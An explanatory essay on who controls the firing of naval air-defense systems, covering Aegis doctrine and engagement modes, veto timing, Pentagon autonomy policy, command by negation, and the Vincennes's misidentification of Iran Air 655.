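In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, Sharp concluded that the combat system could have prevented even the first hit if the crew had used it properly. This is plausible but not certain, because the close-in gun had intermittently failed a test and the missiles came in near the edge of the area it could cover. The crew could have turned the ship to give the gun a better angle, but it held the same course throughout.

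Moncrief's expectation that the Mirage would fly past was also reasonable at first. The U.S. Naval Institute analysis reports 330 similar Iraqi missions in the previous nine months. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day, and Iraq was nearly an ally. A TAO who fired at each Mirage that approached would have killed many pilots who posed no threat to the ship, and might have started a war. The analysis suggests that fear of such a mistake had made crews throughout the force more cautious.

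Moncrief had options other than shooting or waiting. Three days earlier, another Mirage had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. When it was 39 miles away, the crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The Mirage never turned toward the ship. The incident shows that a ship under the same regional command could get ready without firing, though the crew's actions may not have deterred the pilot, who may never have meant to attack.

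Early preparation reduces the risks of both a mistaken shot and a late response when a captain delegates authority. A radio call may bring an answer that prevents a mistaken shot, while manned consoles and armed decoys save time if the aircraft does attack. Some steps carry their own risk, since a pilot may take a fire-control radar lock as a threat and respond to it. But a captain can safely let the tactical action officer (TAO) take most of them without permission because the crew can undo them, whereas a missile strike on an airliner is irreversible.

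Keeping the decision to fire with the captain does not guarantee a better decision. Hutchins and colleagues treat the Stark and the Vincennes as opposite errors, because the Stark's crew failed to engage a real threat and the Vincennes's crew engaged an airliner. But the Vincennes's captain was in the CIC and made the decision himself, so that case is not an example of a TAO with too much authority. The executive officer's presence in the Stark's CIC did not help either, because he had the power to take over but did not know he needed to.

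Two disasters are not enough to estimate how often tactical action officers wait too long to fire or fire when they shouldn't. Investigators study cases in which an officer waited too long, but a correct decision to let an aircraft pass usually leaves no public record.

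## Who decides when Aegis may fire automatically, and who can stop it?

The captain decides when Aegis may fire automatically. The crew writes the conditions in advance as doctrine statements, and the captain chooses which ones to activate. Several people in the combat information center (CIC) can still stop a shot if they have time.

The fullest public account of who controls automatic firing is in Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons. Scharre, a former Army Ranger, interviewed Navy captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS Ramage, and watched Galluch's team run mock engagements in an Aegis simulator. The Navy did not let Scharre record the sailors' exact commands. Official documents support parts of his account, but much of the detail comes from this one interview and demonstration.

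### What a doctrine statement contains

A doctrine statement pairs a set of conditions with an action. The conditions can only concern things Aegis knows about a track, such as its speed, altitude, bearing, range and identity. Real statements are not public, but an invented one might apply to any track that:

- has no friendly or neutral identity
- is within 15 nautical miles
- is approaching from the north, between bearings 300 and 060
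- is flying below 300 feet
- is moving faster than 450 knots

If a track meets all five conditions, Aegis carries out the rule's action, which might be to prepare a missile for an operator's approval or to fire one. The altitude and speed limits exclude most airliners. The bearing limits protect aircraft to the south, but they also mean that a missile from the south would not trigger the rule.

*Army of None* argues that well-written doctrine should not have fired on the airliner the Vincennes shot down, because the airliner was sending a civil transponder code and flying a commercial route. The invented rule above would not have fired on it either. According to Admiral Crowe's endorsement of the Department of Defense inquiry, the airliner was above 13,000 feet and closing at five or six miles a minute (300 to 360 knots) when the captain fired.

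A rule against fighters would need much wider limits, though, and might depend mostly on identity. The Vincennes crew had labeled the airliner "unidentified assumed hostile", so a rule to engage every assumed hostile within 20 miles would have selected it. Such a rule would not have corrected the crew's mistake, because it would have used the identity they had entered.

Scharre's account of the shootdown also differs from the official one. He writes that an Iranian F-14 took off at about the same time as the airliner and that the crew confused the two tracks. Crowe wrote only that the ship might have picked up another aircraft's transponder reply.

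### Who writes, tests and activates the rules

Work on the rules begins months before a deployment. Galluch told Scharre that a doctrine review board, made up of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis, studies the ship's likely missions and the intelligence on the region. The board recommends a set of doctrine statements, and the captain approves them. A destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf may carry different rules from one in the western Pacific, because Iranian and Chinese missiles differ.

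When the ship arrives, the crew tests the rules against the traffic there. A hardware cutout called the Fire Inhibit Switch makes this safe. No voltage can reach the weapons to launch them unless someone inserts a key into the switch and turns it from red to green. With the key at red or removed, the crew can activate a rule and see whether anything nearby would make Aegis fire in peacetime. This is a good test for false alarms, but it covers only the traffic that passes while it is running, and friendly aircraft returning from a battle may fly quite differently.

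According to *Army of None*, only the captain has the authority to activate weapons doctrine, though the captain can delegate that authority in writing to the tactical action officer (TAO). The Stark's captain had also designated his TAO in writing.

Crews group doctrine statements into packages. Non-saturation doctrine is for times when the team can evaluate each threat carefully, and saturation doctrine is for attacks with more threats than the team can handle. Galluch said he would set up the saturation package so that one button activated all of it. He had spent months at a time in the Gulf with no doctrine active, though the statements were tested and ready.

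Changing a rule during a watch takes both access to a console and permission. Brintzinghoffer describes what operators can do to the statements at their stations, and Scharre describes who may authorize it. An operator may therefore be able to change a rule without permission, and public accounts do not explain whether the software would prevent this. An air-defense coordinator who thought a rule was too broad should tell the TAO, who would need the captain's approval to change it unless the written orders already gave that approval.

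### The four engagement modes

Aegis has four settings for engagements. Doctrine statements can apply different settings to different threats at the same time, so Aegis might need a person's approval to fire at aircraft but fire at cruise missiles on its own.

| Mode | What Aegis does | What a person must do for a missile to leave | What a person can do to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target | Select the target, work through the firing solution and press the firing button | Withhold any of these steps |
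| Semi-Auto | Produces part of the firing solution for tracks that meet the rule | Complete the remaining steps and decide to fire | Withhold the decision |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action to fire | Withhold that action |
| Auto-Special | Targets and fires at tracks that meet the rule | Nothing more, once the rule is active and the key is at green | Cancel the engagement or turn the key to red |

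In the first three modes, Aegis launches a missile only if someone in the room acts, while in Auto-Special it launches unless someone stops it. In all four modes, the fire-inhibit key must be at green for a missile to launch.

Scharre timed the demonstration with his watch. A manual shot took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special, a sailor announced the launch within what Scharre calls "a handful of heartbeats" after the TAO turned the key. These are best-case times because Galluch pointed out each target, so nobody had to identify it.

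During the Auto-Special shot, the TAO kept the key at red until the simulated threat appeared, turned it to green on Galluch's order, and turned it back as soon as the missile launched. Used this way, Auto-Special still needed a human action for each shot. But in an attack by many missiles, the crew would have to leave the key at green to gain much from the automation, and one turn of the key would then permit a shot at every track that met the rule.

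### Three kinds of veto

The captain can veto a rule in advance by rejecting the doctrine statement or leaving it inactive. The doctrine review board can recommend against a statement, and a TAO with written authority to activate doctrine can choose not to do so. They have weeks to consider a rule, but they must judge it without seeing the aircraft it will apply to.

Navy orders to stop a single engagement include "hold fire" and "break engage". The captain and the TAO can give such an order for any target, and the air-defense coordinator can cancel air engagements that he or she directs. The missile system supervisor carries out the order at the console. Before launch, the identification supervisor can also block an engagement indirectly by changing the track's identity to friend, which removes it from any rule that excludes friends.

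The crew may still be able to stop an engagement after launch. In the last run Scharre watched, Aegis fired in Auto-Special and Galluch ordered the crew to abort. They pushed a button, and a few seconds later the simulated missile disappeared from the radar display. A real crew would have to find the mistake and press the button before the missile reached its target.

**Disabling launch altogether.** In the simulator, the TAO held the fire-inhibit key and turned it when the captain ordered. On the Vincennes, the captain turned the firing key himself, so who controls the key can vary. Because the key affects all of the ship's weapons, turning it to red to protect one friendly aircraft would also prevent the ship from launching at an incoming missile. Turning the key would not recall a missile already in the air. It is most useful before a fight, when keeping it at red delays a launch only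 by the moment needed to turn it.

Commanders above the ship can also forbid a shot, but they have to reach the ship in time.

### How many seconds a veto lasts

Sea-skimming missiles leave a crew the least time, because the curve of the Earth hides them until they are close. Radar waves bend slightly downward as they pass through the air, so engineers calculate as if the Earth's radius were a third larger than it is. This gives a radar horizon, in kilometers, of about

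4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height)

with both heights in meters. For an antenna 15 meters above the water and a missile flying at 5 meters, the result is 4.12 × (3.87 + 2.24), or about 25 kilometers. A missile flying at 300 meters per second covers that distance in about 84 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all 84 seconds deciding. The deductions below are illustrative and not Navy figures. They assume the ship's interceptor averages 600 meters per second and must destroy the missile at least 5 kilometers away.

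| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Missile's flight from the radar horizon to the ship | 84 |
| Missile's last 5 kilometers | −17 |
| Interceptor's flight out to 5 kilometers | −8 |
| Detection and a steady track | −10 |
| Two spoken reports | −10 |
| Turning the key and pressing the firing button | −5 |
| Left for a decision | 34 |

That is enough time even for the cautious decision-maker in Calfee and Rowe's model, who takes up to 30 seconds, so a person could make a real decision to approve or refuse this shot.

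The time left to decide shrinks quickly under worse conditions. A captain who wants time for a second shot, including five seconds to see that the first has missed, must launch the first about 20 seconds earlier. That leaves 14 seconds, enough only for the model's aggressive decision-maker, who takes up to 10. If clutter from the waves hides the missile until it is 15 kilometers away, it arrives 50 seconds after detection, which leaves no time to decide, even with a single shot. A missile twice as fast, detected at 25 kilometers, leaves about one second to decide.

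Auto-Special removes the wait for approval, which also leaves less time for a veto. Suppose Aegis fires ten seconds after detection, about the limit that *AN/SPY-1 Radar* lists for the system's reaction time. The missile would launch before the two spoken reports reached the TAO, so in practice the TAO could prevent the launch only if already watching that track.

The interceptor would meet the incoming missile about 35 seconds after detection, some 15 kilometers from the ship. A TAO who got the reports at 20 seconds would have about 15 seconds to order an abort and have it take effect. An aggressive decision-maker could do this in time, but a slower one would probably be too late.

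The TAO would also need a reason to abort, and 15 seconds is little time to find one. Few harmless objects fly 5 meters above the sea at 300 meters per second, so the captain can judge much of the risk in advance. By contrast, an aircraft at 4,000 meters comes over the radar horizon about 275 kilometers away and, at 250 meters per second, needs 18 minutes to reach the ship. A crew that detects it early has time to question the pilot, check flight schedules and change its mind, so there is much less reason to let Aegis fire automatically.

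### What Pentagon policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that officials and analysts often cite such a requirement although it does not exist.

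The phrase has no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had left the wording flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. The article distinguishes weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected from those that can select and engage targets themselves. Operator-supervised weapons belong to the second group, but a person watches them and can intervene. Auto-Special fits this description.

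A Department of Defense directive requires three senior Pentagon officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts several categories, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed platform by engaging "materiel targets" in time-critical or saturation attacks. A destroyer using Auto-Special against incoming missiles closely fits this exemption, although the directive's policy section does not name Aegis.

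Exempt systems must still meet the other requirements. Testing must be rigorous, and the controls must give operators clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. The fire-inhibit key and abort button in Scharre's account are consistent with these rules. But the policy section sets no minimum time for a person to intervene, so a system that allows only ten seconds can still qualify as operator-supervised.

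The 2023 directive replaced one from 2012. Scharre (2023) noted that it kept the wording on human judgment but softened the language on testing. Testing and training once had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it does. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted binding limits in national law and a new treaty, and urged the Pentagon to make its reviews of autonomous weapons transparent.

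On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. In a letter that month, Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no public report of a new directive had appeared by early October 2026, so the 2023 version is the latest available.

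The military revised its joint targeting doctrine in April, according to a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026). The new version describes future systems in which artificial intelligence "initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". If that covers every decision to fire, it is hard to reconcile with Auto-Special, in which the human decision may come before the target appears. The official may have meant only newer AI systems, because the same statement then discussed the department's "AI technologies".

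### Is setting the rules in advance enough?

Scharre bases his case for human control mainly on who writes the rules. He contrasts Aegis with the Army's Patriot air-defense system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Patriot crews then had a handful of modes, with rules that designers had written years earlier. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision in the first of those incidents. Galluch had 18 years of experience and had served on three other Aegis ships before he took command of the Ramage. *Army of None* describes Aegis doctrine as a way for such a captain to make some decisions in advance, with advice from the people who will run the system.

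The crew adds to that control by staying aboard to supervise the system, which they can switch off. In an interview with Army AL&T, an Army magazine, Scharre compared an unsupervised weapon searching for targets to an Aegis ship set to Auto-Special and pointed at enemy territory, with everyone sent ashore.

His evidence is weaker on how well this works in combat. He notes that nearly thirty years had passed since the Vincennes incident without a similar one, but he was writing before USS Gettysburg fired on friendly aircraft in 2024. Galluch also says that crews spend long periods with no doctrine active. The years without an accident therefore show that crews are careful about turning on automatic fire, but they are much weaker evidence that it works safely in a confused battle.

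The advocacy group ARI argued in a 2026 policy paper that human supervision "collapses under realistic operational conditions". In its view, automation bias, very short decision times and the speed of the machine leave the supervisor approving the machine's decisions without real scrutiny. The time budget above supports this argument for a fast sea-skimming missile, since Aegis could launch before the TAO had heard about the target. It doesn't show how much Aegis teams over-trust their automation.

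ARI is mainly concerned with newer weapons that use machine learning. It accepts that older systems such as Aegis use fixed if-then rules, which engineers can trace after a failure. Fixed rules also make advance control more credible on Aegis, because a captain can read and test them. But reading and testing the rules does not help when the input is wrong, for example if someone has entered a friendly aircraft as hostile.

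ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Its proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, and the exemption would probably cover Auto-Special against incoming missiles. In the example above, the ship could fire at 15 seconds instead of 10 and still destroy a single missile well beyond 5 kilometers. But the spoken reports would not reach the TAO until 20 seconds, so the extra time would help only someone who was already watching the track.

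## How does command by negation work in a carrier strike group?

A carrier strike group is an aircraft carrier, its air wing and the cruisers and destroyers that escort it, usually under a rear admiral. Under the Navy's composite warfare commander doctrine, the admiral acts as officer in tactical command and delegates each kind of warfare to a separate commander. Under what the Navy calls command by negation, these commanders act without asking permission and report what they do, and the admiral intervenes only to forbid or change an action.

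The air and missile defense commander protects the group from aircraft and missiles. The surface warfare commander deals with enemy ships, and the antisubmarine warfare commander deals with submarines. The head of the destroyer squadron often does both jobs. The strike warfare commander, usually the head of the air wing, runs attacks on targets ashore. The information warfare commander handles intelligence, communications and electronic warfare. The admiral can also appoint commanders for narrower tasks, such as ballistic missile defense, or keep some functions instead of delegating them.

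The warfare commanders have to share ships. Captain P. J. Doerr, who had led a destroyer squadron, explained in a 1986 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that each ship works mainly for one warfare commander, but the others can use it too. For example, a ship towing a sonar array for the antisubmarine commander can still launch an antiship missile when the surface commander orders it.

### Why the Navy adopted it

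In Second World War night battles such as Tassafaronga, in November 1942, American destroyer captains had to get the task force commander's permission to launch torpedoes, and the delay ruined their aim. The U.S. Navy's *Fleet Warfare* (2021), a manual for fleet commanders, contrasts this with the squadron that Captain Arleigh Burke led a year later. Burke had obtained authority to attack as soon as his radar found the enemy. At the Battle of Cape St. George, his ships destroyed three Japanese ships and lost none, although they had also become much better at using radar by then.

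Doerr credits the composite warfare commander doctrine to Captain Stuart Landersman, who commanded a destroyer squadron in the Pacific in the late 1970s. Carrier groups had long assigned air defense to a separate commander, with the call sign Alpha Whiskey. But after Vietnam, admirals concentrated on attacking targets ashore and informally left the defense against submarines and ships to the carrier. The carrier's captain was busy with flight operations, so junior officers kept track of submarines and surface ships with little guidance. Landersman wanted experienced senior officers in charge of these areas as well, so he extended the Alpha Whiskey arrangement to cover submarine and surface defense.

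The Navy was preparing for war with the Soviet Union in the Norwegian Sea and the northwest Pacific. It expected attacks by submarines, surface ships and land-based bombers armed with antiship missiles, possibly all at once. Modern sensors and weapons had such long ranges that one commander might have to coordinate a battle across most of the Norwegian Sea, with only tens of minutes for each decision. Doerr argued that "no single brain" could keep detailed control of such a battle, even with a good staff and computers.

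### Reports that take effect unless someone objects

A warfare commander often reports an action before taking it, in a message that begins "unless otherwise directed", or UNODIR. Suppose the air and missile defense commander reports at 2:00 p.m. that, unless otherwise directed, a destroyer will move 20 miles northeast at 2:30 to close a gap in radar coverage. The admiral's staff has half an hour to object. The antisubmarine commander, who may need that destroyer's sonar where it is, can ask the admiral to stop the move. If the admiral does nothing, the destroyer moves at 2:30 without anyone having to write or wait for an approval.

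*Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article by Australian naval authors in the *Australian Army Journal*, describes the same rule under another name. A subordinate who states an intention in the commander's presence can assume the commander approves unless the commander overrules or changes it. According to the article, this reduces the number of messages a group has to send.

Command by negation works best for actions that take time to begin. If a cruiser reports that it is firing at a missile one minute away, the cruiser will probably have launched its own missile before the admiral can reply. Other cases fall in between, as when Captain Rogers of the Vincennes told his superior he intended to fire at an approaching aircraft. For the most urgent cases, the admiral has to decide the response beforehand. Doerr expected groups to enter a war with the Soviet Union under tight limits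 on radio and radar use, so he wanted them to write out their responses in full before the first engagements.

### A captain with two jobs

The captain of the group's Aegis cruiser has often been its air and missile defense commander. The cruiser has a powerful radar and enough consoles and people to run air defense for the whole group. Its commanding officer also holds the rank of captain, one grade above the commanding officers of most destroyers. Doerr considered a cruiser the best place for this commander, provided the officer learned how to request fighters, tankers and radar aircraft from the carriers and worked with the carriers' operators long enough to build a rapport.

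The cruiser's captain is responsible for the ship as its commanding officer and, as air and missile defense commander, also directs the air defenses of every ship in the group and the fighters assigned to protect it. The cruiser's second tactical action officer (TAO) and its force air-defense coordinator, called "Golf Whiskey" in the Vincennes inquiry, help with the group's defense.

The two jobs compete for the captain's attention, because an engine can fail or a fire can break out on the cruiser during an air raid. They can also compete for equipment. In a humorous sketch published with Doerr's article, Commander George Galdorisi imagined a planning conference for a group's warfare commanders. The surface commander wants to live aboard a destroyer, but its captain expects to be put in charge of air defense and doubts he can spare the consoles or radio circuits.

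More seriously, the dual role removes a check. If a destroyer reports that it is about to fire at an aircraft, the air and missile defense commander can stop it. But if the cruiser is about to fire by mistake, that commander is also the cruiser's captain. The next person who can forbid the shot is the admiral or a watch officer on the admiral's staff, aboard the carrier. In 2024, that staff stayed silent before USS Gettysburg fired on friendly aircraft.

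The Navy has retired most of its cruisers and plans for its newest Arleigh Burke destroyers, the Flight III ships, to take over the air-defense role. It assigns officers with the rank of captain to command them. Some older destroyers have also filled the role while there are few Flight III ships. The commanding officer still has two jobs on any of these ships, so replacing the cruisers will not restore the missing check.

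### What a silent veto needs

A warfare commander who hears no objection to a report may conclude that the admiral agrees, but the same silence can have other causes. The admiral may not have seen the report or may have missed a mistake in it. The admiral may also have objected too late, or on a circuit that nobody was listening to.

A veto works only if the superior sees the action, recognizes that it is wrong, and reaches someone who can stop it in time. Virgadamo (2019), in *Doctrinal Shortfalls in Navy Mission Command*, a thesis by a naval officer, points out that command by negation assumes that the commander can observe what subordinates are doing and can communicate a veto to them.

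Command by negation becomes difficult when ships stop transmitting to avoid detection. Between 1956 and 1972 the Navy tested these conditions in two series of exercises, HAYSTACK and UPTIDE, in which ships spread out and used their radios as little as possible. The commanders could still act on their own because they had helped plan the operation and knew its purpose. But according to the report on one exercise, the overall commander and his dispersed ships had exchanged too little information. In those conditions the admiral can still delegate to subordinates but may not be able to veto their decisions.

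If orders are ambiguous, a superior can see a subordinate's action and still not know whether to countermand it. In October 1944 Admiral Nimitz ordered Admiral Halsey's Third Fleet to cover the American landings in the Philippines. The order added that if an opportunity arose to destroy a major part of the Japanese fleet, doing so would become the primary task. Halsey chased the Japanese carriers and left the San Bernardino Strait unguarded, and enemy battleships came through it. Virgadamo blames Halsey for misunderstanding his task, but a superior who compared Halsey's plan with the written order could have concluded that he was obeying it. Nimitz eventually sent a message asking where Halsey's battleships were, but by then the Japanese were attacking American ships near the landing area.

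A simple calculation illustrates how the three conditions combine. Suppose a superior has a 0.9 chance of seeing a mistaken action, a 0.9 chance of recognizing the mistake after seeing it, and a 0.9 chance of stopping it in time after recognizing it. Each chance assumes that the previous step succeeded, so they can be multiplied:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

More than a quarter of the mistakes would get through, even though each step is fairly reliable. If the steps had 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 chances of succeeding, the veto would work only about half the time. These numbers are invented for illustration.

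A second person who can veto helps only if the two do not fail for the same reason. If each has a 50 percent chance of stopping a mistake and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one stops it is 75 percent. But if both rely on the same wrong identity for a track, they will probably both miss the mistake, and the chance stays close to 50 percent. This can easily happen in a strike group because ships share track identities over Link 16.

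Most of the protection therefore has to come from the warfare commander's own judgment. If the warfare commander makes a serious mistake in one in 100 decisions, a veto that works half the time reduces this to one in 200. Halving the warfare commander's error rate would have the same effect, and it would still help when the radios are off.

### The debate over command by negation

Doerr wrote his 1986 article in reply to critics of the doctrine, including Captain R. C. Powers, who had attacked it the year before. One criticism was that delegation and command by exception discouraged subordinates from taking initiative. Doerr disagreed because the warfare commanders in turn left much of the execution to individual ships.

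Doerr criticized how the Navy practiced the doctrine. Many exercises used a single carrier with a few escorts, which officers thought any good admiral could handle with his own staff. Adding a full set of warfare commanders to such a small group produced too much organization and delegation. Doerr believed that larger Pacific Fleet exercises in 1981, 1983 and 1985 had validated the doctrine, but he based this on the exercise reports and admitted that the Navy had rarely tried it in realistic conditions.

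Later critics described the opposite problem, in which superiors intervene too much. Kikuchi (2024), in *Mission Command in Networked Forces*, cites a 2016 argument that the composite warfare structure had become a tool for micromanagement. In that account, headquarters staffs used chat to send ships "rudder and engine orders", meaning instructions almost as detailed as those a bridge officer gives to the helm. Better communications make it easier for an admiral to see and stop a mistake, but also to interfere when there is none. A warfare commander who expects constant corrections may start waiting for them.

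Much of the current debate compares command by negation with mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in 2012 that the services were using different phrases for the same idea. Schaub (2017), an Army major writing at the Naval War College, disagrees in *Mission Command and the United States Navy*. He accepts that both approaches decentralize execution but argues that they deal with uncertainty differently. Under mission command, subordinates can work with less information because they know the purpose. Command by negation, in his view, depends on a constant flow of reports to a central commander who is supposed to know more than the subordinates do.

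Schaub also argues that command by negation implies a need for approval, which slows decisions and shows a lack of trust. This overstates the doctrine, which tells subordinates to act without delay once they have been given a function. But it may accurately describe how some groups behave. A warfare commander who reports an intention and then waits for a reply is in effect asking for permission.

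Virgadamo's criticism is narrower. Warfare commanders can defend the group without approval, but he does not count defense as initiative. He also argues that an exchange with the superior gives the enemy time. In his view, the structure dates from the 1970s and suits the defense of a single carrier group better than it suits a force of several carriers or a group of ships without a carrier.

He also reports one of the few experiments on the question. Researchers at the Swedish National Defence College had people direct units fighting simulated fires. They compared command by negation with directive command, in which the commander gives the orders, and with a control condition, while varying the number of units and the time pressure. Command by negation performed better overall, by a statistically significant margin, but all the methods did equally badly when there were many units and little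 time.

That result is awkward for the Navy, which adopted the doctrine partly to cope with fast attacks from several directions. It suggests that delegation has limits when the supervisor has too much to follow. It doesn't show that command by negation would fail in a missile raid, because simulated firefighters are a poor substitute for trained warfare commanders with pre-planned responses.

According to Kikuchi, the U.S. Navy formally adopted mission command in its main doctrine publication in April 2020, largely because it expected China to disrupt American communications in a war. The following year, in *Fleet Warfare*, the Navy called command by negation a "nuanced form of mission command" and added that its effectiveness in a global fleet war "has yet to be tested". Kikuchi also sees pressure away from mission command, because the Navy wants to spread its ships out while concentrating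 their fire on the same targets, and someone has to coordinate that over a network.

*Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* treats mission command and command by veto as complementary. It presents command by veto mainly as a way to speed up defensive and routine actions while the commander is present or on the radio. Offensive actions usually allow more time. Treating the two approaches as complementary seems to fit the evidence better than treating them as the same thing, since a submarine captain out of contact needs to know the purpose of the mission, and a superior who cannot be reached cannot veto the captain's decisions.

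### The same habit inside one ship

Captains run their own ships in much the same way. The Australian paper traces the practice to the Second World War and the decade after it, when radar, aircraft and guided missiles gave captains more to follow than they could manage around the clock. Captains began to let warfare officers make decisions, usually about weapons, and intervened only to change or veto them.

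On an Aegis ship, the commanding officer (CO) may sit in the combat information center while the tactical action officer (TAO) runs the watch. Suppose the TAO announces a turn to the north so that more of the ship's weapons can face an approaching aircraft. The ship turns unless the CO objects. If the CO knows that another warship is close by to the north, they say so, and the TAO chooses a different course.

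Australian captains give a warfare officer full, partial or conditional authority for each sensitive activity. For example, the officer might answer a radio challenge from a foreign warship with an approved reply and inform the captain immediately afterward. The limits can change with the level of threat, the readiness of the weapons and whether the captain is in the room. The officer may always act in self-defense, but the captain never delegates the launch of cruise missiles against targets on land.

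The paper applies the same reasoning to automation on Australia's three Hobart-class destroyers, which also use Aegis. When the crew sets the system to fire unless someone intervenes, the person watching it faces the same difficulties as an admiral commanding by negation, but usually has only seconds to overcome them.

A CO in the same room as the TAO can hear an order as it is given and stop it without using a radio. But a CO who is present may still not know what is happening, as was the case with the Stark's executive officer. The CO can also find it just as hard as an admiral would to recognize a mistake, because the CO and TAO look at the same displays and hear the same reports. Each may also rely too much on the other. The CO may stay silent out of trust in the TAO, who takes the silence to mean that the CO has checked the decision and agrees.

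Negation also works only down the chain of command. An identification supervisor who believes the captain is about to fire on an airliner cannot forbid the shot and has to persuade someone who can. The Navy's term for speaking up this way, and persisting if nobody listens, is "forceful backup."

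## Why did the Vincennes team misread an airliner in 1988?

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. The crew believed they were shooting at an F-14, a fighter the United States had supplied to Iran before its revolution.

Aegis tracked the airliner correctly. The ship's tapes show that the aircraft climbed steadily from takeoff, stayed inside its airway and sent a civil transponder code. The crew made mistakes when reading, announcing and relaying the data, so the team's division of labor is very important to explaining the error.

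Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Department of Defense inquiry, could reconstruct the computers' picture second by second, but he had weaker evidence about what the crew did. His team could not extract data from the display system, so the tapes do not show what the captain, the tactical action officer (TAO) or the force air-defense coordinator did at their consoles. For most of what people saw and said, Fogarty relied on their memories, which often contradicted the tapes. The public version of his report also leaves out names and many passages.

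### What the crew expected

The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civil aircraft shared. Fighters had flown from there in April during a sea battle with the U.S. Navy. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off and headed toward the ship.

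Airliners were far more common than fighters over the Gulf, with more than 1,000 commercial flights a week. But of the 150 aircraft that American ships challenged by radio in the month before the shootdown, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. A crew that judged by this experience would expect an aircraft it challenged to be military. Ships had mostly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, however, so this experience was a poor guide to identifying an aircraft that had just taken off.

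The ships also had little information about airline traffic. The task force sent them its first airline schedule on 28 June, five days before the shootdown. It listed Flight 655 for 9:50 a.m., but the airliner left at 10:17.

### The seven minutes

The SPY-1 radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away at 10:17 a.m. Iranian time, and Captain Rogers decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds later. General Crist estimated that Rogers had known of a possible threat for about four minutes of that time, while Fogarty estimated three minutes and 40 seconds. Both figures include the time Rogers spent dealing with the gunboats. Crist also estimated that Rogers had less than a minute for the decision itself, counting only the time after the aircraft came within about ten miles.

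The ranges and altitudes below come from the ship's recorded data and from radio warnings that matched it. The times of some events are less exact because Fogarty had to work them out from testimony.

| Time | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | In the combat information center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | The ship's air-defense coordinator orders radio challenges |
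| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor announces an F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | An officer suggests that it may be an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | The tactical information coordinator starts calling out the range |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 10:24 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

At 10:21 the force air-defense coordinator told the staff of Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander, that the ship would engage at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Admiral Less agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link and could not check the identification himself.

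### How the airliner became an F-14

Aegis interrogated aircraft transponders and attached each reply to a track. The Vincennes's identification supervisor could also read replies on a separate panel, the remote control indicator, but these did not always correspond to a track. Aegis received only Mode 3 replies from the airliner, with the code 6760. But at about 10:20 the identification supervisor reported a military Mode 2 reply on his panel, with the code 1100. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code.

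The panel accepted replies only from the distance operators set with a range gate. When the identification supervisor first selected the airliner, he placed the gate over Bandar Abbas. The gate did not follow the track, so he had to move it by hand. According to Fogarty's analysis, he left it there for almost 90 seconds, while the airliner flew six or seven miles toward the ship.

A military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas probably sent the Mode 2 reply, though nobody could confirm which aircraft had replied. The airliner almost certainly did not send it, since Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode 2 equipment. A signal from the ground at Bandar Abbas would not normally have reached a ship so far away, but that morning the air near the sea formed a duct, a layer that traps radio waves and carries them beyond the horizon.

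Based on one reading, the identification supervisor announced on the voice net that the aircraft "breaks as F-14". Within about a minute, and without any new evidence, another operator labeled the track "F-14" on the large screens, and the force air-defense coordinator reported an inbound F-14 to Admiral Less's staff. The ship also began addressing its warnings on the military distress frequency to an "Iranian fighter".

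Some team members had evidence against the misidentification. The tactical information coordinator interrogated the aircraft again and got only a Mode 3 reply. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode 3, so the reply did not prove the aircraft was civilian, but it should have raised doubts about the Mode 2 reading. A minute later, the officer recording events behind Captain Rogers saw the aircraft slowly climbing. He jumped up and told Rogers and the force air-defense coordinator that it was "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial air. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The public record includes no further discussion of the suggestion.

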